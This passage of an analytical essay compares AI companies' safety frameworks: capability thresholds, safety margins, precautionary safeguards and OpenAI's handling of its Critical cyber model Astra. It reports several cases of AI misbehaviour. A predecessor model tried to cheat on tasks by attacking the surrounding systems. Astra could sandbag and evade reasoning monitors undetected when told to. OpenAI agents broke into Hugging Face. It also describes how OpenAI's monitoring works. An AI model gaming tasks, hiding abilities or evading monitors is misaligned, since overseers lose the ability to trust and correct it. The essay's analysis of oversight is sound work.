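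For known weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. But it no longer sets out a fixed list of controls for future levels, an approach it found "overly rigid". It prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue, in this case that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI rated models both before and after applying safeguards, and would release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower. Good filters could therefore lower a model's rating without changing its underlying abilities.

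In April 2025 OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels, which it said played no part in its practical work, and redefined High and Critical to describe only capability. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented kind of route. For example, a model that can help novices create a known biological threat is High, and one that can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat is Critical.

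A High model needs security controls during development and protection against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified those safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first Critical model, for cybersecurity.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 change, defends the lower levels because they helped readers place a model on a scale from no danger to critical danger. Removing them made it harder for outsiders to follow gradual progress, but had less effect on safeguards, since everyone had already accepted the release of Medium models.

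Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. To set a level, the company traces the main ways a model could cause severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. Tests trigger an alert before a model is expected to reach a critical level, and staff then prepare a response. Before releasing a model that has reached one, they must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

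Version 3.1 also added "tracked capability levels" for dangers that are significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and another covers models that might be able to evade basic oversight. These levels require a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards, but no safety case.

The table applies the four-part test to each design.

| Design | Condition | Action | Who decides | If safeguards are not ready |
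| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Tests show abilities of the next level | That level's safeguards | An officer oversees compliance; the board approves changes | Pause training or delay release |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Staff cannot show that the model is far enough below a threshold | ASL-3 standards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Temporary measures, then withdrawal; pause training |
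| Anthropic, 2026 | A described ability, judged on all the evidence | For known weapons, maintain ASL-3 protections | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Delay promised only in some circumstances |
| OpenAI, 2023 | One of four risk levels | Reduce the risk to Medium before release | Company leadership; the board can overrule it | No release; no further development at Critical |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before release, and during development at Critical | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No release; halt development at Critical |
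| Google DeepMind, 2026 | A critical or tracked level | Security and deployment measures | "The appropriate governance function" | No external release |

All six designs are far closer to being operational than principles 19 to 21. Google DeepMind's is the vaguest about who decides, because it doesn't specify which person or committee is the "governance function". Anthropic's 2026 version is weaker than its earlier versions on the last part of the test.

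The companies have also moved from lists of measures towards written arguments for safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any leading model continues reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. An argument can account for circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the policy, but a list is easier to check because an outsider can see whether a control exists without judging the strength of an argument.

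### Where safeguards follow expected impact

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to that of principle 21. In September 2025, the company described its framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity" (Google DeepMind, 2025), which leaves out probability. The 2026 version includes probability by calling for safeguards "proportionate with expected impact". The critical level for weapons also refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but Google DeepMind gives no figures for the harm or its probability.

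The company bases its security recommendations on the likely attackers, society's defences and how much security would slow innovation, as well as on the model's ability. It uses the five levels of protection for model weights defined by RAND, a research institute. For weapons risks, it recommends slightly more than level 2. Some of these weapons are hard to defend against, which favours strong security, but the attackers who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be skilled thieves. It recommends the same level for cyberattacks because defenders can adapt and stricter security would slow innovation. For a model that could automate the work of the company's AI researchers, it recommends level 4.

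Capability is only one factor in risk, alongside the number of attackers and the other terms in Murray and colleagues' model. A capability threshold is the same whether a company offers its AI model to 500 vetted scientists or 500 million members of the public.

When companies choose safeguards, they consider some of the factors that the thresholds leave out. Google DeepMind considers the size of a release and past misuse, and OpenAI can rely partly on restricting access to people it trusts. These adjustments apply only once a model has reached a threshold. If the number of attackers grew tenfold while a model remained just below the threshold, the expected harm could rise tenfold without triggering the extra safeguards.

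Thresholds also divide a continuous risk into a few large steps. Suppose a model without safeguards would cause 10 expected deaths a year at a test score of 40, and ten times as many for every further 20 points. Ordinary safeguards prevent half the deaths. Stronger safeguards, required at scores of 60 and above, prevent 99%.

| Test score | Expected deaths without safeguards | Share prevented | Expected deaths remaining |
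| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 59 | 89 | 50% | 45 |
| 60 | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 99% | 100 |

A model that scores 59 is slightly less capable than one that scores 60 but leaves about 45 times as much risk. Above 60, the remaining risk grows again because the safeguards stay the same while the danger increases.

More steps would make these jumps smaller, as Google DeepMind's tracked levels do for weapons. But each step needs its own safeguards and a test accurate enough to separate it from the next. If the test is accurate only to within five points and the thresholds are three points apart, a model's placement would depend mostly on chance.

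A new threshold also helps only if it brings stronger protection. In Anthropic's 2026 policy, the threshold for new chemical or biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. For its own models, Anthropic plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers. It recommends that the industry make theft and misuse difficult even for well-resourced attackers, which would probably require security at about RAND's level 4. From the first threshold to the second, the possible harm increases much more clearly than the protection Anthropic promises on its own.

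### The missing risk limit

Simeon Campos, founder of SaferAI, argued in October 2023 that responsible scaling policies were weak risk management because they did not state how much risk was acceptable. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power start by setting an acceptable level of risk, a step that an AI company skips when it starts with a capability threshold.

In the table's example, if the company accepted at most 10 expected deaths a year, ordinary safeguards would be enough up to a score of about 46, and the stronger ones up to 80. Those scores would be its thresholds. If it accepted at most one expected death a year, both thresholds would be 20 points lower. Without a stated limit, nobody outside the company can tell whether a threshold of 60 is too high, too low or about right.

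The standards for safeguards are also imprecise. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google DeepMind promises to make it "acceptable", and Anthropic's 2025 test was whether attackers were "highly unlikely" to succeed. "Highly unlikely" could describe a success rate of one in 100 or one in 100,000. If 10,000 people tried in a year, the first rate would mean 100 successes and the second would probably mean none. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, says that because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, the framework "isn’t much of a commitment".

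Defenders of capability thresholds can reply, as Koessler and colleagues do, that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. The curve in the example is invented, and no company could draw a reliable one. Companies therefore have good reason not to base a release decision on a risk estimate alone, but little reason to leave their risk limit unstated, because Koessler and colleagues also wanted companies to use risk limits when choosing their thresholds.

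Another reply is that early numbers can be wrong and hard to meet. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, so staff rushed evaluations when they could have been improving them. In its review of the first year, Anthropic reported that one round had finished three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. The three-month limit was still useful because staff could see that they had missed it and had to explain why, whereas a promise to test "regularly" would have given them no missed deadline to report.

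Anthropic has since moved some way towards Campos's position. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must assess the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must do this in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. But Anthropic still sets no limit in advance, so it decides how much risk is acceptable after assessing the risk.

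Campos's objection is therefore strongest as an argument for disclosure. A company could publish the harm and probability it had in mind when it set a threshold, admit that both were rough, and still use capability tests for everyday decisions. Readers could then dispute the limit and the estimate separately.

Nate Soares, who had found principle 21 too vague in 2017, read the policies that companies sent to the British government before the Bletchley summit. He wrote in October 2023 that none was close to adequate, though some were better than others in important ways. He also thought the government should have asked for independent risk assessments. Publishing a limit would not address that criticism, because the company that wants to release a model would still judge whether the model was within it.

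Outsiders now have a larger role, but rarely a decisive one. OpenAI uses external testers when it thinks a release deserves deeper testing and suitable testers are available. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it has followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. Since 2026, it has also had to get a public outside review of any Risk Report that covers very advanced models and omits information readers would need. The reviewers can disagree with Anthropic in public, but they can't stop a release.

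### Independent grades

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

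SaferAI is Campos's organisation, and its criteria include numerical limits on risk, so the low scores partly reflect his objection. The 52% figure is harder to dismiss. It suggests that companies could improve considerably by adopting practices their rivals already use, without waiting for better science.

The Future of Life Institute also grades companies. In its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, independent experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. The grades cover much more than the frameworks, including present-day harms and how openly companies share information, so a company's grade can change even if its thresholds don't.

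METR counts which elements appear in 12 companies' policies, without grading their quality. All 12 cover accountability, nine specify how often to test, and eight include conditions for halting development. By this count, a third of the policies lack a halting condition, which is the most common way to supply the last part of operational form. The count is generous because it includes both firm promises to stop and heavily qualified ones.

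The grades matter more now that governments build on these frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. A law that requires a company to publish and follow its own framework can make the company's promises more binding, but it doesn't lower a threshold that the company set too high.

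## What developers do when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

A company can follow its own framework only if it can tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI could not tell for some of the models they built in 2025 and 2026, and both applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. A decision to add safeguards on this basis is a precautionary trigger.

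### Why tests understate what a model can do

A model that fails a test for a dangerous capability may still have it, because testers who used better methods or tried for longer might have found it. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet "truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models".

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Suppose a model gives a working answer to a dangerous question in 2% of attempts. Testers who ask 20 times have a 67% chance of never seeing one. If 1,000 people each ask 20 times after release, they will get about 400 working answers. Testers can also miss a capability by writing poor prompts, leaving out a tool that an attacker would use, or examining a large model partway through training, before the fine-tuning that would make it better at the task.

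A released model can also become more dangerous without being changed, as people find better prompts and write software that lets it use tools and check its own work. In 2024 Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after a model's main training, including these, were equivalent to tripling computing power each year. The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can get everything out of a model that people on the internet will after its release. Companies should therefore assume that others will get more out of a model than their own testers did, and set thresholds accordingly.

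Models that recognise a test may also hold back an ability they would show in ordinary use.

Tests can also overestimate a model's capabilities. The questions may have been in the model's training data, and a model that answers written questions about viruses well may be little help to a novice in a laboratory. The companies' rules guard mainly against underestimates, because these can leave a dangerous model without safeguards, while an overestimate leads to some unnecessary ones.

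### The safety margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy

A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the test result that triggers action and the level of capability the company considers dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic expressed its margin in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as computing power. It estimated effective compute from a model's performance, for example how well the model predicted text it had not seen.

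Anthropic promised to retest its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. It designed the tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. The table applies both figures to an example in which danger begins at 60 units of effective compute, so the tests give a warning from 10 units upwards.

| Effective compute when tested | Result | Further increase needed to reach danger |
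| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.4 | No warning | 25-fold |
| 9.6 | No warning | 6.3-fold |
| 38.4 | Warning | 1.6-fold |

The test at 9.6 units is just below the warning level, so this is close to the worst case, but the next test still comes before the model reaches the danger level. A threefold buffer would have been too small, because tests would then give a warning only from 20 units, and a company that tested at 19 and again at 76 would pass the danger level without noticing. The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests, and Anthropic made it larger still so that training could continue while staff completed the tests.

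If a test gave a warning and the next level's protections against theft were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could write new tests if the old ones had proved too cautious. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until those protections were in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down access to the weights and decide whether to delete them. If its testers had missed something in a released model, Anthropic planned to stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses had become an emergency.

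The margin left after a warning also had to cover later improvements. Anthropic estimated that these multiply effective compute threefold a year, which would use up the 1.6-fold margin in the table in about five months. The policy's three-monthly tests would have caught this in time, since effective compute would grow about 1.3-fold between tests. Over six months it would grow about 1.7-fold, more than the margin. Anthropic later dropped the three-monthly schedule because it rushed staff.

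The scheme depends on dangerous abilities showing some signs before they fully develop. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* questions this because in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, fully emerged over a fivefold increase in computing power. Another ability might therefore change the risk over a threefold increase or less, which would make Anthropic's testing interval potentially unsafe. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, OpenAI promised in 2023 to test at least every time effective compute doubled.

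The arithmetic supports the objection. With tests at every fourfold increase, at least one must fall inside a fivefold range, but a threefold range could fit between two of them. Testing at every doubling would put at least one test inside the threefold range, but it requires twice as many tests, six instead of three over a 64-fold increase. Anthropic accepted that more dangerous levels might call for testing at every doubling.

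The third number in the 2023 policy concerned elicitation. A model counted as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of its training cost would make it dangerous. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers had to consider what someone could achieve with another $1 million. Anthropic had thieves in mind, since someone who steals a model pays only for the further work. It also expected that 1% would almost certainly be enough to remove a model's safety training.

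### From a fixed margin to a burden of proof

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule. It had found that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced. It still hoped to use a precise buffer one day, but thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be. Instead, staff would match the effort they expected from real attackers and informally forecast how much a model's results might improve before the next full round of tests.

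Replacing the 1% rule was probably an improvement, because the rule based the testers' effort on the company's training costs when it should have based it on an attacker's resources. For a $1 billion training run, 1% is $10 million, far more than most criminal groups would spend, while for a $5 million run it is $50,000.

Dropping the sixfold buffer is harder to defend. Anthropic could not show that six was better than five or ten, but anyone could check whether it had kept to six. An informal forecast can become more optimistic from one model to the next without anyone outside the company noticing.

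Anthropic kept some of the margin in other forms. Staff had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even with ordinary improvements in widely available techniques, and they allowed for changes that a thief or a customer might make to it in the following months. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. For automated AI research, the margin came from testing models on easier work. Staff could conclude that a model was unable to automate the company's research if it could not handle a wide range of programming jobs that take an expert two to eight hours. This doesn't require converting test scores into effective compute, but it assumes that any model able to automate the research could also do the programming jobs.

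The larger change was in the burden of proof. Under the 2023 policy, a model kept its existing safeguards unless a test gave a warning. From October 2024, staff had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would act "as though the model has surpassed" the threshold, which meant installing the stronger safeguards and checking whether the model needed the next level's as well. In a footnote, Anthropic foresaw that there might be a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

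The burden of proof can greatly affect when a company adds safeguards. For example, one company might add them only when a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, while another might add them unless the chance is below 5%. These percentages are invented because Anthropic's policy has none.

| Chance that the model is dangerous, on the evidence | Safeguards if danger is more likely than not | Safeguards unless the chance is below 5% |
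| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Existing | Existing |
| 20% | Existing | Stronger |
| 80% | Stronger | Stronger |

The companies disagree only about the model in the middle row. Whether the stricter company is right depends on what the safeguards cost. By the earlier break-even calculation, a 20% chance of losing 100 justifies safeguards that cost 5 but not 30. Requiring developers to show that a model is safe therefore makes sense when safeguards cost little compared with the possible harm. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost.

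Someone also has to judge whether a burden of proof has been met. In court, that person has no stake in the result. At Anthropic, staff made their case to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who both worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

### The 2025 decisions on biology

Anthropic applied the new rule within eight months, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. Unlike with every earlier model, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not determined that the model had done so.

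The evidence was a general increase in the models' knowledge of such weapons, especially biological ones. The protections included the classifiers, access controls and tighter security that Anthropic had planned for ASL-3, as well as rewards for people who reported jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes similar preparations in June 2025, when the company's models were approaching its High threshold for biology. OpenAI announced plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, bring in outside experts and add security controls. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run programs for its user, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it called the decision precautionary. In August it treated the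 main reasoning model in GPT-5 the same way.

Two competing companies therefore accepted the burden of applying safeguards within a few months of each other, though either could have argued that its model had not been proven dangerous. But neither delayed its model for long, and both had already spent months building the safeguards. These decisions show that companies will apply safeguards they have ready. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do if it had none ready.

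### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still could not say whether its models had crossed the threshold, and it described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not a strong argument that the risk was high either.

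Anthropic looked for better evidence, including by supporting a large trial in which people did practical laboratory work. The results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that the company has more powerful models by the time they finish.

A slow trial can show that current models are dangerous but not that they are safe. Suppose a trial takes eight months and the company releases a new model every four. The results describe a model two generations old. If that model gave novices substantial help, the newest one probably would too, but if it gave little help, the newest might still give a great deal. A company that has to prove safety will therefore find it hard to resolve the uncertainty except by confirming the danger, and may have to keep its precautionary safeguards indefinitely.

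Anthropic blamed the immature science of testing, but its own wording was probably also responsible, because two experts could agree on how much a model had helped novices in a trial and still disagree about whether the help was significant. Anthropic had reason to keep its list of worrying abilities confidential, but an attacker would learn very little from a target such as "novices complete 25 percentage points more of the steps." If Anthropic had published one, a trial could have settled the question.

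Anthropic protected its own models despite the ambiguity, but it had a weaker case for asking anyone else to act. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would convince governments and other developers that a danger existed. Saying "we cannot rule it out" was much less persuasive, which was one reason Anthropic rewrote the policy that month.

### OpenAI and the Astra model

OpenAI faced the same uncertainty about cybersecurity in August 2026 and resolved it in 25 days. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

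OpenAI acted on a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments. It stopped internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection for its weights. It also began monitoring all agentic use of Astra, including in training and tests. A Critical model needs these kinds of controls during development, and OpenAI applied them before it had decided that Astra was Critical.

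OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives more detail about the slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller experiments to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many other tasks also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

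The new monitoring began with detectors that inspected a model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text it produces at each step. They passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerted staff, who were to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This applied to a single task the same burden of proof that Anthropic adopted for whole models.

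OpenAI's monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered, though this varied widely.

### What caused the pause

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The capability threshold may not fully explain the delay, given its timing. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Astra was not involved. In its account of 1 September, OpenAI said that the two-week pause followed that break-in and was meant to harden the systems in which it trained models.

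The threshold is a more likely cause of the steps of 7 August, which OpenAI explicitly linked to its Preparedness Framework, and of the extra monitoring of Astra. The company attributed the wider slowdown to both developments together. It might have paused the training without any framework, because its agents had just attacked another company, but it might also have resumed sooner if Astra had looked harmless. The published accounts don't separate the two causes, so the two-week pause is poor evidence that a threshold alone can stop a company's training.

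### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI set new safety and security requirements and then, on 28 August, restarted a large training run it had paused. This was apparently the run still on hold ten days earlier. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's evidence was much more direct than anything Anthropic had for biology. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, Astra took over a computer through a well-protected browser when the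 browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

Researchers can safely test whether a software attack works by trying it on their own machines, but nobody can run the equivalent test for a pathogen. This probably explains why OpenAI could move from uncertainty to a finding in under a month, while Anthropic could not do so in nine. OpenAI's finding still required some judgment, because the definition refers to "many" well-protected critical systems and the company's published examples came from browsers and an operating system.

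Two days later OpenAI released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, having decided that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber abilities, with more defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

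Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with the remaining 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone. It had other safeguards, including classifiers and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, but did not publish a figure for how often an attack would get past all the safeguards together.

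OpenAI also tested for attacks that no user had asked for. It gave models extremely hard security tasks on which they could cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of trouble. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break restrictions overall. However, a low score from such a model is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability, so it is harder to prove that a threshold is far away.

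In August OpenAI wrote that it needed to go beyond the current Preparedness Framework, which governed these decisions, and promised to develop the framework to cover both training and release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the promise as a rewrite already under way. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new safety documents for training runs.

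OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from research to release. By then OpenAI monitored most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. These publications describe new practices, but none is a new version of the Preparedness Framework, and the April 2025 version still appears to have been current in early December 2026. OpenAI therefore released its first Critical model under rules it had already described as too narrow, though it had added safeguards that those rules did not spell out.

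### Caution about future AI or about present tests

The Capability Caution Principle is to avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities. A company makes such an assumption when it treats a model's failure on a test as proof that the model lacks an ability. Anthropic avoided this assumption through its rule of acting as though the model had crossed the threshold, and to that extent precautionary triggers apply the principle.

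But these triggers mainly made up for weak measurement of models that already existed. If a cheap, instant test had shown exactly how much Claude Opus 4 could help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic could have decided about the model in an afternoon, without relying on precaution. It would still have known nothing about the abilities of future models, which are the subject of the principle. Every precautionary decision about biology in 2025 was a response to doubt about a present model, so even an executive convinced that AI would stop improving the following year could have approved them all.

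Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is closer to the principle, because a forecast can be enough to meet it. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Acting on such a forecast gives a company time to prepare, but outsiders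 can't check a forecast the way they can check a test result.

Leaving a margin for later improvement also applies the principle in a small way, because the developer does not assume that a model's present performance is its limit. Anthropic left room in 2023 for a sixfold increase in effective compute, and in 2024 for better techniques in the months after a test.

The difference matters as tests improve. A safeguard adopted only because tests were poor can reasonably lapse if a better test shows that the model is harmless, and spending on better tests may be worth more than spending on further precautions. The safety margin for later gains in the model's capabilities should stay, because even a perfect test measures the model only as it is on the day of the test.

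## Planning for capabilities not yet reached and dangers not yet identified

A safety margin of a few months helps only with models similar to the current one. A developer that takes principle 19 seriously also needs plans for far more capable models and a way to notice dangers that are not on its list.

### Anthropic's promise to stay one level ahead

In 2023 Anthropic defined no level above ASL-3. It offered only guesses about ASL-4, and its table of levels had an ellipsis for anything higher. The company compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it" and expected definitions of later levels to be out of date soon.

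Instead, Anthropic promised that once tests showed a model in training was nearing ASL-3, it would not train the model further until it had described what an ASL-4 model could do and written tests for those abilities. It would define ASL-5 before training ASL-4 models, and so on. This suits principle 19 well because it assumes no top level and doesn't require anyone to describe distant models in detail.

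Anthropic guessed that releasing an ASL-4 model without safeguards might cause millions of deaths, or that the model might survive and copy itself in the real world until people made a focused effort to stop it. Anthropic also expected testing to become harder, because a model might hide its abilities during a test and the combined abilities of many models working together might be hard to predict. OpenAI later found that Astra could hide its abilities during a test when told to.

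Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It said that keeping the promise would have added "unnecessary complexity" because capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. This explanation has some merit. Each dangerous ability had had its own threshold since October 2024, and a model might help a state weapons programme long before it could speed up AI research, so there was no longer a single next level to define.

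But Anthropic could have made the same promise separately for each ability, and in the same revision it partly did. It added a higher weapons threshold, for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and split its AI research threshold in two. It left the safeguards for the higher weapons threshold to "a future update", but promised to describe the safeguards for any threshold before training or releasing a model that reached it. It also promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

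The new promise gives engineers less time to build safeguards. Suppose the safeguards for a higher threshold take 18 months to build, and a company's models take 12 months to reach it from the threshold below. If the company works out what safeguards it needs when it reaches the lower threshold, it must later hold a model back for six months, compared with 18 months if it works this out only at the higher one. The 2023 promise strictly covered only abilities and tests, but engineers can hardly start on safeguards until they know what the danger is.

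### Arguments in place of levels

Since February 2026, Anthropic has asked for arguments about safety at future capability levels in place of lists of controls. The most demanding of these arguments concern AI that can automate research. A developer should show that neither its users, even those backed by the most powerful states, nor its own staff, including the chief executive, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should also treat its evidence with suspicion, because AI systems may have done much of the research behind the risk assessment and could have manipulated it. Anthropic recommends these standards for the whole industry and does not promise to meet them alone.

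The company considers lists too rigid because it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. A list written now might require two employees to approve any access to a model's weights, but that would offer little protection against a model that could impersonate both of them.

A board or a regulator can also demand an argument for safety however capable a model becomes, whereas a list of controls for ASL-4 does not cover a model beyond ASL-4. This difference already matters because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, and version 3.4 of its policy has no higher threshold for that danger.

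One problem with arguments, Anthropic concedes, is that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best remedy would be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. But it acknowledges that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for the outside reviews it wants of its Risk Reports. For now, Anthropic normally decides for itself whether its arguments are adequate.

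OpenAI's standard for safeguards has a similar weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a promise to sufficiently minimise the risk sounds "necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level". Because the same standard fits every level, engineers can't use it to work out what to build for the next one.

The loss of lead time seems to me the more serious cost, though Anthropic has tried to make up for it.

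Engineers can start work on a list of safeguards years ahead, but they can't finish a safety argument about a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic therefore publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals, and grades its own progress toward them. Its plans include "moonshot" research on protecting models from the best-resourced attackers, and logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. The goals are not firm commitments, although Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one merely because it can't meet it.

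Anthropic could have combined the two approaches, as building codes do when they set minimum strengths for beams but let engineers argue for unusual designs. A short list of minimum controls for each future threshold would have given staff something to build, and the company could have revised the list as it learned more.

### A threshold with no safeguards attached

For each High threshold in its 2025 framework, OpenAI lists the kinds of safeguards it expects to need. For Critical, it lists none in any of the three categories and promises only to halt development until it has specified some. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached it before the update, and OpenAI described the safeguards when it announced the finding.

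A halt is a substantive but costly response, so OpenAI has good reason to prepare before it needs one. But the plan is weakened because OpenAI itself writes the standard for ending the halt. It may write that standard while a nearly finished model is on hold, and outsiders have no earlier draft for comparison, so they cannot check whether the company has lowered its requirements.

Another problem with OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is how long it would take to confirm that a model had reached it. One way to reach it is for a model to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and keep up that pace for several months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that about three generations would pass before anyone could confirm this. OpenAI's earlier warning sign is a superhuman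 AI research scientist, but Mowshowitz thought that was also set far too high.

### How OpenAI looked for unknown dangers

In December 2023 OpenAI wrote that its list of dangers was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It gave its Preparedness team the job of finding others, which it called "unknown unknowns", by following new research and watching how people misused released models. In a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board, the team would argue for tracking any new danger it found. The advisory group would assess the case, the leaders would decide, and the board could overrule them.

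In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry, who led the team, called the attitude behind this "paranoia." He warned that a company can carefully check everything that seems natural to check and still miss something important.

OpenAI also sought ideas from the public through a contest, described in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, that offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best accounts of an unusual but plausible danger. Hundreds of people entered. Winning ideas included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, crashing planes by interfering with their radio frequencies, and tampering with patients' doses of medicine. The contest produced some new scenarios, but roughly 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion, which OpenAI was already tracking, so it was better evidence of what people already feared.

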